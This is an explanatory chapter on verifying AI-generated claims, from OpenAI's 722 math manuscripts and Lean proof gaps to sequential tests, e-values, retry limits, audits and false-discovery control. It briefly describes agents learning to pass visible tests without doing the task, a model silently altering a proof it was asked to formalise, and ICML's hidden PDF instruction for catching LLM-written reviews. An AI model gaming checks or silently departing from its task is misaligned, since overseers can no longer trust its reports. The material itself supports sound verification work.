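On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

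A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). A company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, and the company promised to withdraw any manuscript it could not fix (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

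Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn (0.4%), but that is not an estimate of how many are wrong. One reader can find a sign error in an afternoon, while confirming a major result can take experts months or years, so false claims may be settled before true ones, the reverse of the refund example. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

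Most of these claims were still pending in late November. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has spared him several technical difficulties in his own work. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it.

A reader can reasonably do different things with each kind of manuscript:

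| Kind of manuscript | What it establishes | Reasonable use for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof, and someone competent has compared the formal statement with the claim | The theorem, though not necessarily the written argument | Cite the theorem as proved, and name the version of the Lean file |
| Lean proof, but nobody has made that comparison | The formal statement, whatever it turns out to mean | Make the comparison before relying on the result |
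| No Lean proof | Nothing yet | Look for ideas, test special cases, and present any consequences as conditional on the result |
| Withdrawn | Nothing, because the published argument fails | Treat the question as open, since the claim may still be true |

Kim could therefore publish a theorem that begins "if this case of the Hodge conjecture holds", and remove the condition once experts confirm the proof. He should also name the version of the proof he used. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI will publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

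### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the paper claims. The reader should also check the file for extra axioms and for the keyword "sorry", which lets Lean skip a missing step.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that a Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

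They found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the paper controls a function's behaviour using four additional derivatives, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader can therefore rely on the Lean proof of the final theorem with some confidence, but needs to check the four-derivative lemma separately before using it.

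A public announcement can also claim more than either version proves. On 26 October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties. In his view, weak existence is all that the released Lean proof shows. Woit is a harsh critic of the project, but other experts can check this objection by comparing two written statements, without working through the 1,147-page manuscript.

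### How pending claims go wrong

People often cite a pending claim as if it were established. A study claiming that ChatGPT improves learning collected hundreds of citations before its publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Retracting a paper doesn't automatically correct the work that relied on it, so the record of a pending claim should list what depends on the claim. The risk also grows with the number of pending claims a conclusion needs. With three independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 73%.

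Vague labels make this worse. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The manager relied on a website that listed them as "open", but the site's owner explained that this meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Zong and Zhang warn that even the label "unverified" may make a paper seem more legitimate, and suggest the more specific "no qualified evaluation recorded".

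A deployer who holds a claim back for checking should also hold back the announcement, or else publish the evidence with it. Otherwise the claim can gain publicity before outsiders are able to check it. OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. That would have been a sensible precaution if OpenAI had not already announced the result. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that nobody outside could challenge the announcement for a month.

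Reports can also be put on hold faster than anyone settles them, creating a backlog that Zong and Zhang call *verification debt*. Suppose the company puts 1,400 reports on hold every month but can settle only 1,200. After a year, 2,400 reports are waiting, and a new one waits two months, which costs about $120, compared with $27 for rejecting it immediately. If the company has no expert to turn to, it should stop adding reports once about 540 are waiting, because at 40 settled per day, a new one would then wait so long that holding it would cost more than rejecting it.

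The most expensive mistake in the refund example would be to count expired claims as accepted. Some ticketing software closes inactive cases automatically, and other programs may then treat the task as complete. After two weeks, 326 refund reports are still open, and 288 of them are false. Accepting them all would cost $115,200, and rejecting them all would cost $1,520. When a claim expires, its owner should have to settle it, apply a default based on the updated probability, or extend the deadline and give a reason. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add Lean proofs "as we obtain them", which sets no deadline for confirming or withdrawing an unchecked manuscript.

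### Challenge windows

Some systems accept a claim unless somebody disputes it before a deadline. In US federal civil cases, a party normally has 30 days to answer a written request to admit a fact. If it doesn't answer in time, the court treats the fact as admitted. *Optimistic rollups*, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it, typically allow about a week for anyone to prove a result wrong before withdrawals become final.

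A challenge window takes little work when most claims are true, because no one has to confirm the true ones. The more false claims people would challenge in time, the more likely it is that an unchallenged claim is true. If customers disputed 90% of the company's 500 false reports within a week and none of the true ones, only 0.5% of the undisputed reports would be false. If they disputed 20% of the false reports, the share would be 4%, only slightly below the original 5%.

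Silence can also make a claim more likely to be false if someone should have confirmed it by now. After a week without a complaint, the chance that a flagged refund report is false falls slightly, from 32% to 27%. But if the bank hasn't confirmed the refund either, the chance is 65%, and a challenge window that counts only complaints would not detect this higher risk.

People also need access to the evidence and a reason to examine it. A customer who doesn't know they were owed a refund has no reason to complain about a false report of one. Rollups often require anyone who posts a result to put down a deposit, which they lose if someone proves the result wrong.

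Delaying all 10,000 reports for a week, at $2 per report per day, would cost the company $140,000, more than twice the $58,000 it costs to follow the check. It could instead act on most reports immediately and allow a week for disputes, as long as it can reverse its actions.

Each of OpenAI's manuscripts stays in the collection unless somebody finds an error that OpenAI can't repair, which is something like a challenge window with no closing date. The lack of a reported error is therefore good evidence that a manuscript is correct if several specialists have read it closely, but almost no evidence if nobody has managed to follow it.

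## Repeating a check and deciding when to stop

The company can wait for better evidence, and it can also produce more by running a check again. If it repeats a check, it has to decide how many times to run it and when the verdicts are strong enough to act on.

### How evidence adds up

Each flag from the company's check multiplies the odds that a report is false by nine, and each pass divides them by nine. If the runs make their errors independently, the company can multiply these likelihood ratios together, so after two flags the odds are 81 to 19. A flag and a pass cancel out, so only the difference between the number of flags and the number of passes matters:

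| Verdicts so far | Chance that the report is false |
|---|---|
| Two more passes than flags | 0.06% |
| One more pass than flags | 0.6% |
| Equal numbers | 5% |
| One more flag than passes | 32% |
| Two more flags than passes | 81% |
| Three more flags than passes | 97% |

Suppose the company runs the check again on the 1,400 flagged reports. It flags 405 of the 450 false ones a second time, but only 95 of the 950 true ones. If the company rejects those 500 reports and accepts everything else, its errors cost $41,800, compared with $58,000 when it rejected all 1,400. The $41,800 does not include the price of the extra checks.

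Repeated checks are independent if a true report that the check wrongly flagged once is no more likely than other true reports to be wrongly flagged again, and likewise for false reports that it wrongly passed. Repeated runs of a program that compares a report with a log are not independent at all, because the program returns the same verdict every time. Model judges vary from run to run, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that repeated evaluation can improve them. But once the random variation has averaged out, more votes from the same judge cannot correct the errors it makes consistently, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) points out.

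Some checks are designed so that repeated runs are independent. Suppose an AI system says it has multiplied two large matrices correctly. Freivalds' test multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five tests with fresh random columns at most about 3% of the time. This holds however the system arrived at its answer, because the tester chooses the columns at random.

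Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use this test as an example of verifying a claim without seeing how the model reached it. They also point out that when a single failure rejects the claim, each added check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the person's mistakes cause a correct product to fail 2% of tests, it passes all five only 90% of the time.

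### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s when to stop collecting evidence of this kind. His *sequential probability ratio test* keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios and compares it with two boundaries after every check:

reject if the product ≥ (1 − miss limit) / (false-accusation limit)

accept if the product ≤ (miss limit) / (1 − false-accusation limit)

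The test continues while the product is between the two boundaries. If the company wants to reject at most 5% of true reports and accept at most 10% of false ones, the boundaries are 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. A single flag gives a product of 9, which is too low to reject the report, and a single pass gives 0.111, which is slightly too high to accept it. The test ends in rejection when flags outnumber passes by two, which gives 81, or in acceptance when passes outnumber flags by two, which gives 0.012.

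The first two verdicts agree 82% of the time, so most tests end after two checks, and the average is 2.4 per report. The test reaches the wrong conclusion for 1.2% of true reports and 1.2% of false ones. Both rates are well within their limits because the product jumps from 9 to 81 and can't stop near 18. Taking the majority verdict of three checks on every report would be wrong 2.8% of the time and would use more checks. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Wald with showing that his test is optimal for deciding between two fully specified possibilities, meaning that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer checks on average.

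The boundaries do not depend on the base rate. For the telecom tasks, where 0.4% of declarations are false, a report with a lead of two flags has only a 25% chance of being false. A deployer who knows the base rate can instead keep checking until the probability that the report is false is high enough to reject it or low enough to accept it.

Mistakes in the likelihood ratio also multiply. If the check's real false-alarm rate is 15%, one flag multiplies the odds by six, and two flags multiply them by 36 rather than the 81 the company assumes.

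### Repeated looks at a fixed cut-off

A company that doesn't keep a running product may instead check every open report once a day and reject a report the first time the check flags it. This is simpler but worse, because each repeat is another chance to wrongly flag a true report. If each check wrongly flags 10% of true reports and the errors are independent, the company will have rejected 19% of true reports after two days, 41% after five and 65% after ten, even though the check is no less accurate than before.

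Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a general version of this for the opposite error, releasing a bad answer the first time its score looks good enough. If the chance of a misleading score at each check is at least *c*, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one in *T* checks is at least 1 − e^(−*cT*). So even if *c* is tiny, an error is certain to happen eventually if the checks go on forever.

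Pooling all the evidence so far doesn't solve the problem if the company applies an ordinary significance test every time it checks. Such a test calculates a *p-value*, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong against the report if the report is true, and rejects the report when the p-value is below 5%. This limits the chance of rejecting a true report to 5% for a single test planned in advance. But if the company recalculates the p-value after each new observation and stops as soon as it is low enough, it is certain to reject a true report eventually.

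### E-values and Ville's inequality

An *e-value* measures evidence in a way that allows for repeated checks. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the report is true, so a large e-value is evidence that the report is false.

We can picture this as a series of bets. Someone who doubts the report starts with $1 and bets on each verdict at odds that would be fair if the report were true. With the company's check, a flag multiplies the money by nine and a pass divides it by nine. If the report is true, a flag has a 10% chance and a pass a 90% chance, so the average multiplier is 0.10 × 9 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 1, and the doubter can't expect to profit. If the report is false, the average multiplier is about 8.1, so a large gain is evidence against the report.

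The doubter's money over time is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that remains an e-value whenever the company decides to stop. *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often luck alone can make it large:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α, if the report is true) ≤ α

To limit false accusations to 5%, the company rejects a report when the product of likelihood ratios reaches 20. With this check, that again takes a lead of two flags. Even if the company keeps checking forever, a true report has a 1 in 81 chance of reaching that lead.

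The limit covers every check ever run on the report, so nobody has to decide in advance how many to run. The company can stop when its budget runs out, look at the evidence, and start again a week later. The drawback is that one check is rarely enough to decide. In a single planned test, one flag from a check with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% could be enough to reject a report, but that flag is worth at most 20 even if the check catches every false report. Wald's upper boundary was slightly lower, at 18, because his test also stops when the evidence favours the report, which gives a true report fewer chances to be rejected.

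### E-valuator

An agent's work takes many steps, and a deployer may want to stop a failing run before it finishes. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, developed a method for this. It takes the scores that any existing verifier gives after each step and decides when they are bad enough to flag the run. In this setting, a false alarm is a flag on a run that would have ended with a correct answer. The method works as follows:

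1. Collect past runs with their scores and known outcomes, and divide them randomly into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates from the scores so far how likely the run is to fail. Divide the odds of failure by the starting odds to get an estimated likelihood ratio, which the paper calls a *density ratio*. If 40% of runs fail, the starting odds are 2 to 3. If the classifier then puts the chance of failure at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 6.
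3. In the second half, keep only the successful runs and record the highest ratio that each one reached at any step.
4. Sort these maximum values and choose the threshold from them with the same calculation that Tong and colleagues use to set a cut-off.
5. Flag a new run as soon as its ratio exceeds the threshold.

Using the maximum accounts for repeated checks. If a successful run looks bad at one step out of 20, that step's score is the one used to set the threshold, so the threshold already allows for a false alarm at any of the 20 steps.

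As with Tong and colleagues' method, a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs. These must all be in the second half, so a deployer needs about 118 successful runs in total, plus some failures to train the classifier. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest ratio that any of them reached, and with fewer the method never flags anything. The 5% limit and the 5% chance of exceeding it add up, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 10% when averaged over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn. To keep that average below 5%, the researchers would use a 4.5% limit with 99.5% confidence, which requires 116 successful runs in the second half.

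Ville's inequality would give a threshold of 20 without any of this, but only if the likelihood ratios were exact. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a variant of that threshold on their estimated ratios, and it exceeded the false-alarm limit on four of six datasets. E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six, which covered mathematics and question answering and used three different agents. The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, show how the methods differ when the limit is 40%:

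| Method | False-alarm rate | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own scores, with the limit as the cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's own scores, with E-valuator's way of setting the threshold | 12% | 36% |

The methods in the last two rows use the same procedure to choose a threshold, but E-valuator catches more than twice as many failures because it combines all the scores so far into a likelihood ratio. Few deployers would tolerate 31% false alarms, though, and the verifiers in these tests were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

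Stopping runs early saves money but loses correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The competing methods needed more than 98% of the original tokens to reach similar accuracy. E-valuator was therefore the best of these methods, but a deployer would have to value saving tokens highly to accept the lower accuracy.

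Recalibrating the verifier's scores does not remove the need to set the threshold this way. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly calibrated score puts the chance of success at 0.5% for 99% of runs and at 50% for the other 1%. Flagging every run with a chance below 1% would flag about half of all the successful runs, because there are so many low-scoring runs that even their low success rate produces about half the successes.

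The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the method catches or how likely a flagged run is to fail. Like Tong and colleagues' guarantee, it may no longer hold when the deployer changes the agent or gives it different work. Because the limit applies to all successful runs together, one type of task can have far more false alarms than the limit if others have fewer.

### When the AI can try again

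Repetition can also favour false reports. Many systems send rejected work back to the agent and check it again. The company's check passes 10% of false reports, so an agent that can't do a task but keeps submitting false reports has a 41% chance of getting one through within five independent attempts.

Retrying also has a benefit, because it lets an agent that did the work recover from a false alarm. Suppose the company's agents can never do 5% of their tasks and always do the others correctly. The number of attempts it allows then has these effects:

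| Attempts allowed | False reports that pass | True reports rejected | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | $58,000 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | $41,800 |
| 3 | 136 | 10 | $54,600 |
| 5 | 205 | 0 | $81,900 |
| 10 | 326 | 0 | $130,300 |

A second attempt is worth allowing because it removes most of the false accusations. After that, few remain, and each extra attempt mainly lets more false reports through.

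Retries do no such harm if every attempt has the same chance of being wrong. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyze a system that retries until an answer passes *t* independent checks. The odds that the accepted answer is wrong are

(error rate / (1 − error rate)) × (chance of passing a wrong answer / chance of passing a right one)^t

An accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong whether it passed on the first attempt or the tenth. If 5% of attempts are wrong and each gets one check, 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. Requiring answers to pass two checks reduces this to 0.06%. This matters in long jobs where each step depends on the one before. In a job with 16 steps, the chance of at least one undetected error falls from 9% to 1%.

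Real tasks probably fall between these two cases. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out 16-step chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply between points in the chain, so a single rate did not describe the data. The more the difficulty varies, the larger the share of later attempts that are at tasks the agent can't do. An agent that sees why its work failed may also learn to pass the check without doing the task, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the visible tests.

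Cho and Sun use an e-process to limit the chance of releasing an answer to a task the system can't do to at most α. They first collect wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. If they have 99 of these and four score at least as well as a new answer, the new answer gets a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 5%. The method converts each p-value to an e-value, multiplies the e-values from successive attempts, and releases the current answer when the product reaches 1/α. Several fairly good scores can therefore justify a release even if no single one would. In a test on short Python problems, the method stopped too early with a wrong program less often than rules that waited for high confidence or a stable score.

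The pool must be at least as hard to distinguish from correct work as the wrong answers the system will produce later. Cho and Sun show how the guarantee weakens if the pool falls slightly short of this. Suppose the limit is 5%, one attempt can multiply the evidence by at most ten, and the distribution of p-values is off by up to one percentage point at each attempt. After ten attempts, the guaranteed limit rises to 13%.

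### Setting the passing score and the attempt limit together

The number of attempts a deployer can safely allow depends on how strict the check is. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (November 2026), Cho and Sun use labelled examples to choose both the passing score and the limit on attempts. The system releases the first answer that reaches the passing score and sends the task to a human expert if none does within the limit.

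The researchers tested the method on questions about financial reports. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, answered each question, and a stronger one, gpt-6-luna, scored the answer and suggested corrections. Each candidate rule combined a passing score (0.90, 0.95 or 1.00) with a limit of one to ten attempts, making 30 rules in total. The researchers ran the system on pilot questions, giving each a randomly chosen passing score, and labelled the first answer that passed. An answer that passed on the third attempt provided evidence about every rule with that passing score and a limit of three or more.

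For each rule, they calculated the probability of seeing so few errors if at least 5% of its released answers were wrong. After correcting for testing 30 rules at once, they approved only rules for which this probability was very low, and chose the approved rule that released the most answers. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose true error rate among released answers, which is usually what a deployer cares about most, is above 5%.

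More attempts clearly improved the answers. On the calibration questions, accuracy rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% on the second and 89% on the tenth. That still left 11% wrong, so the system could not simply release every final answer. The researchers compared their method with rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row and use no labels:

| Rule | Answers released | Released answers that were wrong |
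|---|---|---|
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 81.6% | 6.7% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| Chosen with 1,000 labels | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Chosen with 5,000 labels | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The last two rows are averages over 30 repetitions. With 1,000 labels, the method approved no rule in 27 of the 30 repetitions and sent every question to an expert. With 5,000 labels, it nearly always chose a passing score of 1.00 and a limit of ten attempts.

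Five thousand labels is a lot of work to automate a quarter of the questions. The number was high partly because perfect scores were rare, so most labels went to the two looser passing scores. A deployer who expected only the strictest score to qualify could probably manage with fewer. The final error rate of 1.2% is far below the 5% limit, so a passing score between 0.95 and 1.00 might have released more answers safely, if the verifier gives such scores often enough.

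A separate test on 1,476 harder questions shows why neither setting is safe to choose alone:

| Passing score | Attempts allowed | Answers released | Released answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 62.9% | 14.4% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 18.3% | 1.5% |

At a passing score of 0.90, 25% of the answers that passed only on a later attempt were wrong, compared with 13% of those that passed on the first attempt. At a passing score of 1.00, only two of the 238 answers that passed on a later attempt were wrong. Extra attempts therefore did harm when the check was lenient and helped when it was strict. Even so, with 800 labels, the method could not approve any rule for these questions at the 5% limit.

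The number of labels needed rises steeply as a rule's error rate approaches the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, 600 labels were usually enough to approve a rule that released 90% of answers with an error rate of 5%. With an error rate of 9%, 16,300 labels were needed. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this steep rise, because running the AI more often reveals how many answers pass but not how many are right. The study's "expert" labels were the benchmark's answers with some corrections, and the researchers left out 377 questions that had no reliable answer. Real experts would sometimes disagree or make mistakes, which the guarantee does not allow for.

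### Auditing a whole system

An auditor can also use sequential tests to examine a system as a whole, for example to find out whether it does badly on some group of cases. The natural way to search is to try a few cases, follow up anything suspicious, and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, because the auditor chooses both the cases and the stopping point after seeing results.

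Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to make such an audit valid. They define a failure as any group that makes up at least 5% of cases and on which the system's accuracy is below a target. Two opposing hypotheses are then under test:

- **The model's hypothesis:** no such group exists. Wrong answers in the groups the auditor selects count against it.
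- **The auditor's hypothesis:** the auditor's way of searching will have found a failing group by the time it has examined a set number of cases, and will stay on failing groups from then on. Right answers after that point count against it.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process, and the audit stops when either one reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% error limit. Suppose the target accuracy is 80% and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is only 50%. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence against the model's hypothesis by 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough to reject it. If the group's accuracy really is 50%, the audit would need about 15 cases on average.

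The experiments gave similar numbers. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions, and an auditor who knew where to look could show this with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find the weakness themselves needed more. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that didn't know the categories still learned to concentrate on the ones where the system did worst.

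Rejecting the model's hypothesis gives the stronger conclusion, because it shows, within the 5% error limit, that a failing group exists. If the auditor's hypothesis is rejected instead, we learn only that this auditor's way of searching did not keep finding failures. In the chemistry experiment, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a serious weakness. A pass is evidence that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's method would eventually find any failing group that exists.

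An adaptive audit also can't replace random samples for estimating a base rate. If the fictional company's auditor searched for the kinds of task on which agents file the most false reports, the share of false reports among the cases examined would be much higher than 5% and would mostly reflect how well the auditor had searched.

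## Checking many declarations at once

A 5% limit on false accusations can be reasonable for one report but still allow hundreds of false accusations across 10,000 reports. If a check wrongly flags 5% of true declarations and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 20 true declarations is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out that for 100 true declarations, the chance is above 99%. At the same 5% rate, the fictional company should expect about 475 false accusations among its 9,500 true reports.

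The 5% limit also doesn't tell the manager what share of her flags are wrong, because that depends on the base rate too.

### Limiting errors across a whole batch

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of making even one false accusation in the whole batch. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false accusations:

false discovery rate = average of (false accusations / flags), counted as 0 if there are no flags

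The false discovery rate is close to one minus the check's precision, so it is about 68% for the company's original check. A limit on this rate allows more false accusations as the number of correct flags grows, so it is easier to meet than an equal limit on the family-wise error rate.

The family-wise error rate is the better target when a single false accusation would do serious harm. In March 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had used language models to write reviews after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two phrases in the review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance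 of being picked. The method flagged 795 reviews, and a person inspected every one. The organisers put the family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, at 0.0001. A 5% limit on the false discovery rate would have allowed about 40 of the 795 flags to be wrong.

ICML could use such a strict limit because a match between random phrases is extremely strong evidence. The usual way to limit the family-wise error rate is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the limit by the number of tests. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ICML's method, shows how this can make a check useless. One version of its hidden instruction asks for one of 1,200 possible opening phrases, so a human reviewer could have up to a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the assigned phrase by luck. For 10,000 reviews and a 5% limit, Bonferroni requires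 evidence that would arise by luck only once in 200,000 cases. Since even a perfect match is weaker evidence than that, the test could never flag anyone.

Rao and colleagues' alternative first counts how many reviews begin with any of the 1,200 phrases, without looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. If people wrote all the reviews and 60 of them begin with a listed phrase, each of the 60 has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching its own paper's phrase. The chance of any false match is then at most 60/1,200, or 5%. If more than 60 reviews begin with a listed phrase, the method sets aside some reviews or phrases until the count is low enough. A longer list allows more flags, and one with 109,989 made-up citations would allow about 5,500. When Rao and colleagues tested their approach on more than 10,000 reviews, it produced no false positives.

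A limit on the false discovery rate suits a batch of flags that someone will investigate, because a few wasted investigations matter little if most find something. In *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, Gao (2026) starts from the number of findings a researcher wants and uses the data to set the error level, up to a reasonable maximum. A team that can investigate 200 flags a month could use this method to learn what error rate to expect among them.

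A deployer that can estimate how much each kind of error costs may not need either limit. The company's costs justify rejecting flagged reports even though 68% of them are true. If it capped the false discovery rate at 5% because researchers often do, it would miss many more falsehoods than those costs justify.

The same choice arises when a deployer decides which claims to keep in an AI-written answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts limiting the chance that any included claim is false with limiting the share of included claims that are false. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the expected share is 1%, but the chance of at least one false claim is 18%. A lawyer filing citations in court should care about the 18%, while someone compiling a reading list can reasonably use the 1%. A stricter confidence cut-off can never raise the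 chance of including a false claim, but it can raise the share of claims that are false. For example, if the claim with the highest confidence is false, a cut-off that keeps only that claim raises the share to 100%.

### Turning scores into p-values

The standard procedures for many tests need a p-value for each declaration. The company can calculate one from a calibration set of true declarations:

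p = (1 + number of true calibration declarations at least as suspicious) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

This method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. A true report from the same stream is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration reports, so its p-value is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time.

The size of the calibration set limits how low a p-value can go. With the company's 100 true reports, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. To test 10,000 reports with Bonferroni at 5%, the company would need p-values as low as 0.000005, which takes at least 199,999 true calibration reports. The procedure in the next section could flag 200 reports with p-values of 0.001, which takes only 999.

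### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for limiting the false discovery rate. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and compares the *k*-th one with a threshold of *k* × α / *m*, where α is the limit on the false discovery rate. It then finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags the declarations with the *k* lowest p-values.

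Here is the calculation for ten declarations at 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | No |

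The procedure flags five declarations. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005 and flags two, while an uncorrected test compares every p-value with 0.05 and flags six. If the fourth p-value had been 0.022, it would have exceeded its limit, but the procedure would still have flagged that declaration because the fifth p-value was within its limit.

We can see why this works by estimating the share of flags that are mistakes. If all ten declarations were true, we would expect about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them to have a p-value of 0.024 or lower by chance. The procedure flags five, so the estimated share of mistakes is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Flagging the sixth declaration too would raise the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is over the limit.

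The same estimate works for the company's scores. About 1.6% of true reports score 80 or more, so 10,000 true reports would produce about 158 such scores. The company has 475 scores in that range, so the estimated false discovery rate is 33%, slightly above the actual 32%. To get down to 5%, the company would need a cut-off well above 80, and its check may not separate true reports from false ones well enough for that.

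### Certifying declarations as true

So far, the null hypothesis in each test has been that a declaration is true. A deployer who wants a list of declarations to rely on can instead use the null hypothesis that a declaration is false. A low p-value is then evidence that the declaration is true, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of falsehoods among the declarations the deployer certifies.

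Statisticians call this *conformal selection*. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply it to the output of AI models as follows:

1. Collect past outputs and establish whether each one is acceptable, for example by comparing it with an expert's answer.
2. Use some of them to train a simple model that predicts whether an output is acceptable, and set the rest aside for calibration.
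3. Give each new output a p-value: one plus the number of unacceptable calibration outputs that the predictor rated at least as highly, divided by one plus the size of the whole calibration set.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and certify the outputs it selects.

The p-value takes the base rate into account because it is calculated by dividing by the whole calibration set, including the acceptable outputs. Suppose the company calibrates on a random sample of 999 reports, about 50 of them false, and five of the false ones have suspicion scores below 60. A new report that scores just under 60 gets a p-value of about 6/1,000, or 0.6%. About 8,600 of the 10,000 new reports score below 60. If the company wants at most 1% of certified reports to be false, the limit for the highest p-value in this group is 0.86%. Since 0.6% is below that limit, the company can certify the whole group.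 Using the company's balanced set of 100 true and 100 false reports would make these p-values about ten times too high, because false reports are ten times as common in it.

If the company tolerated 5% falsehoods, it could accept nearly everything without using the check, because only 5% of its reports are false. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, the error rate likewise stopped rising once the limit was loose enough to certify every output.

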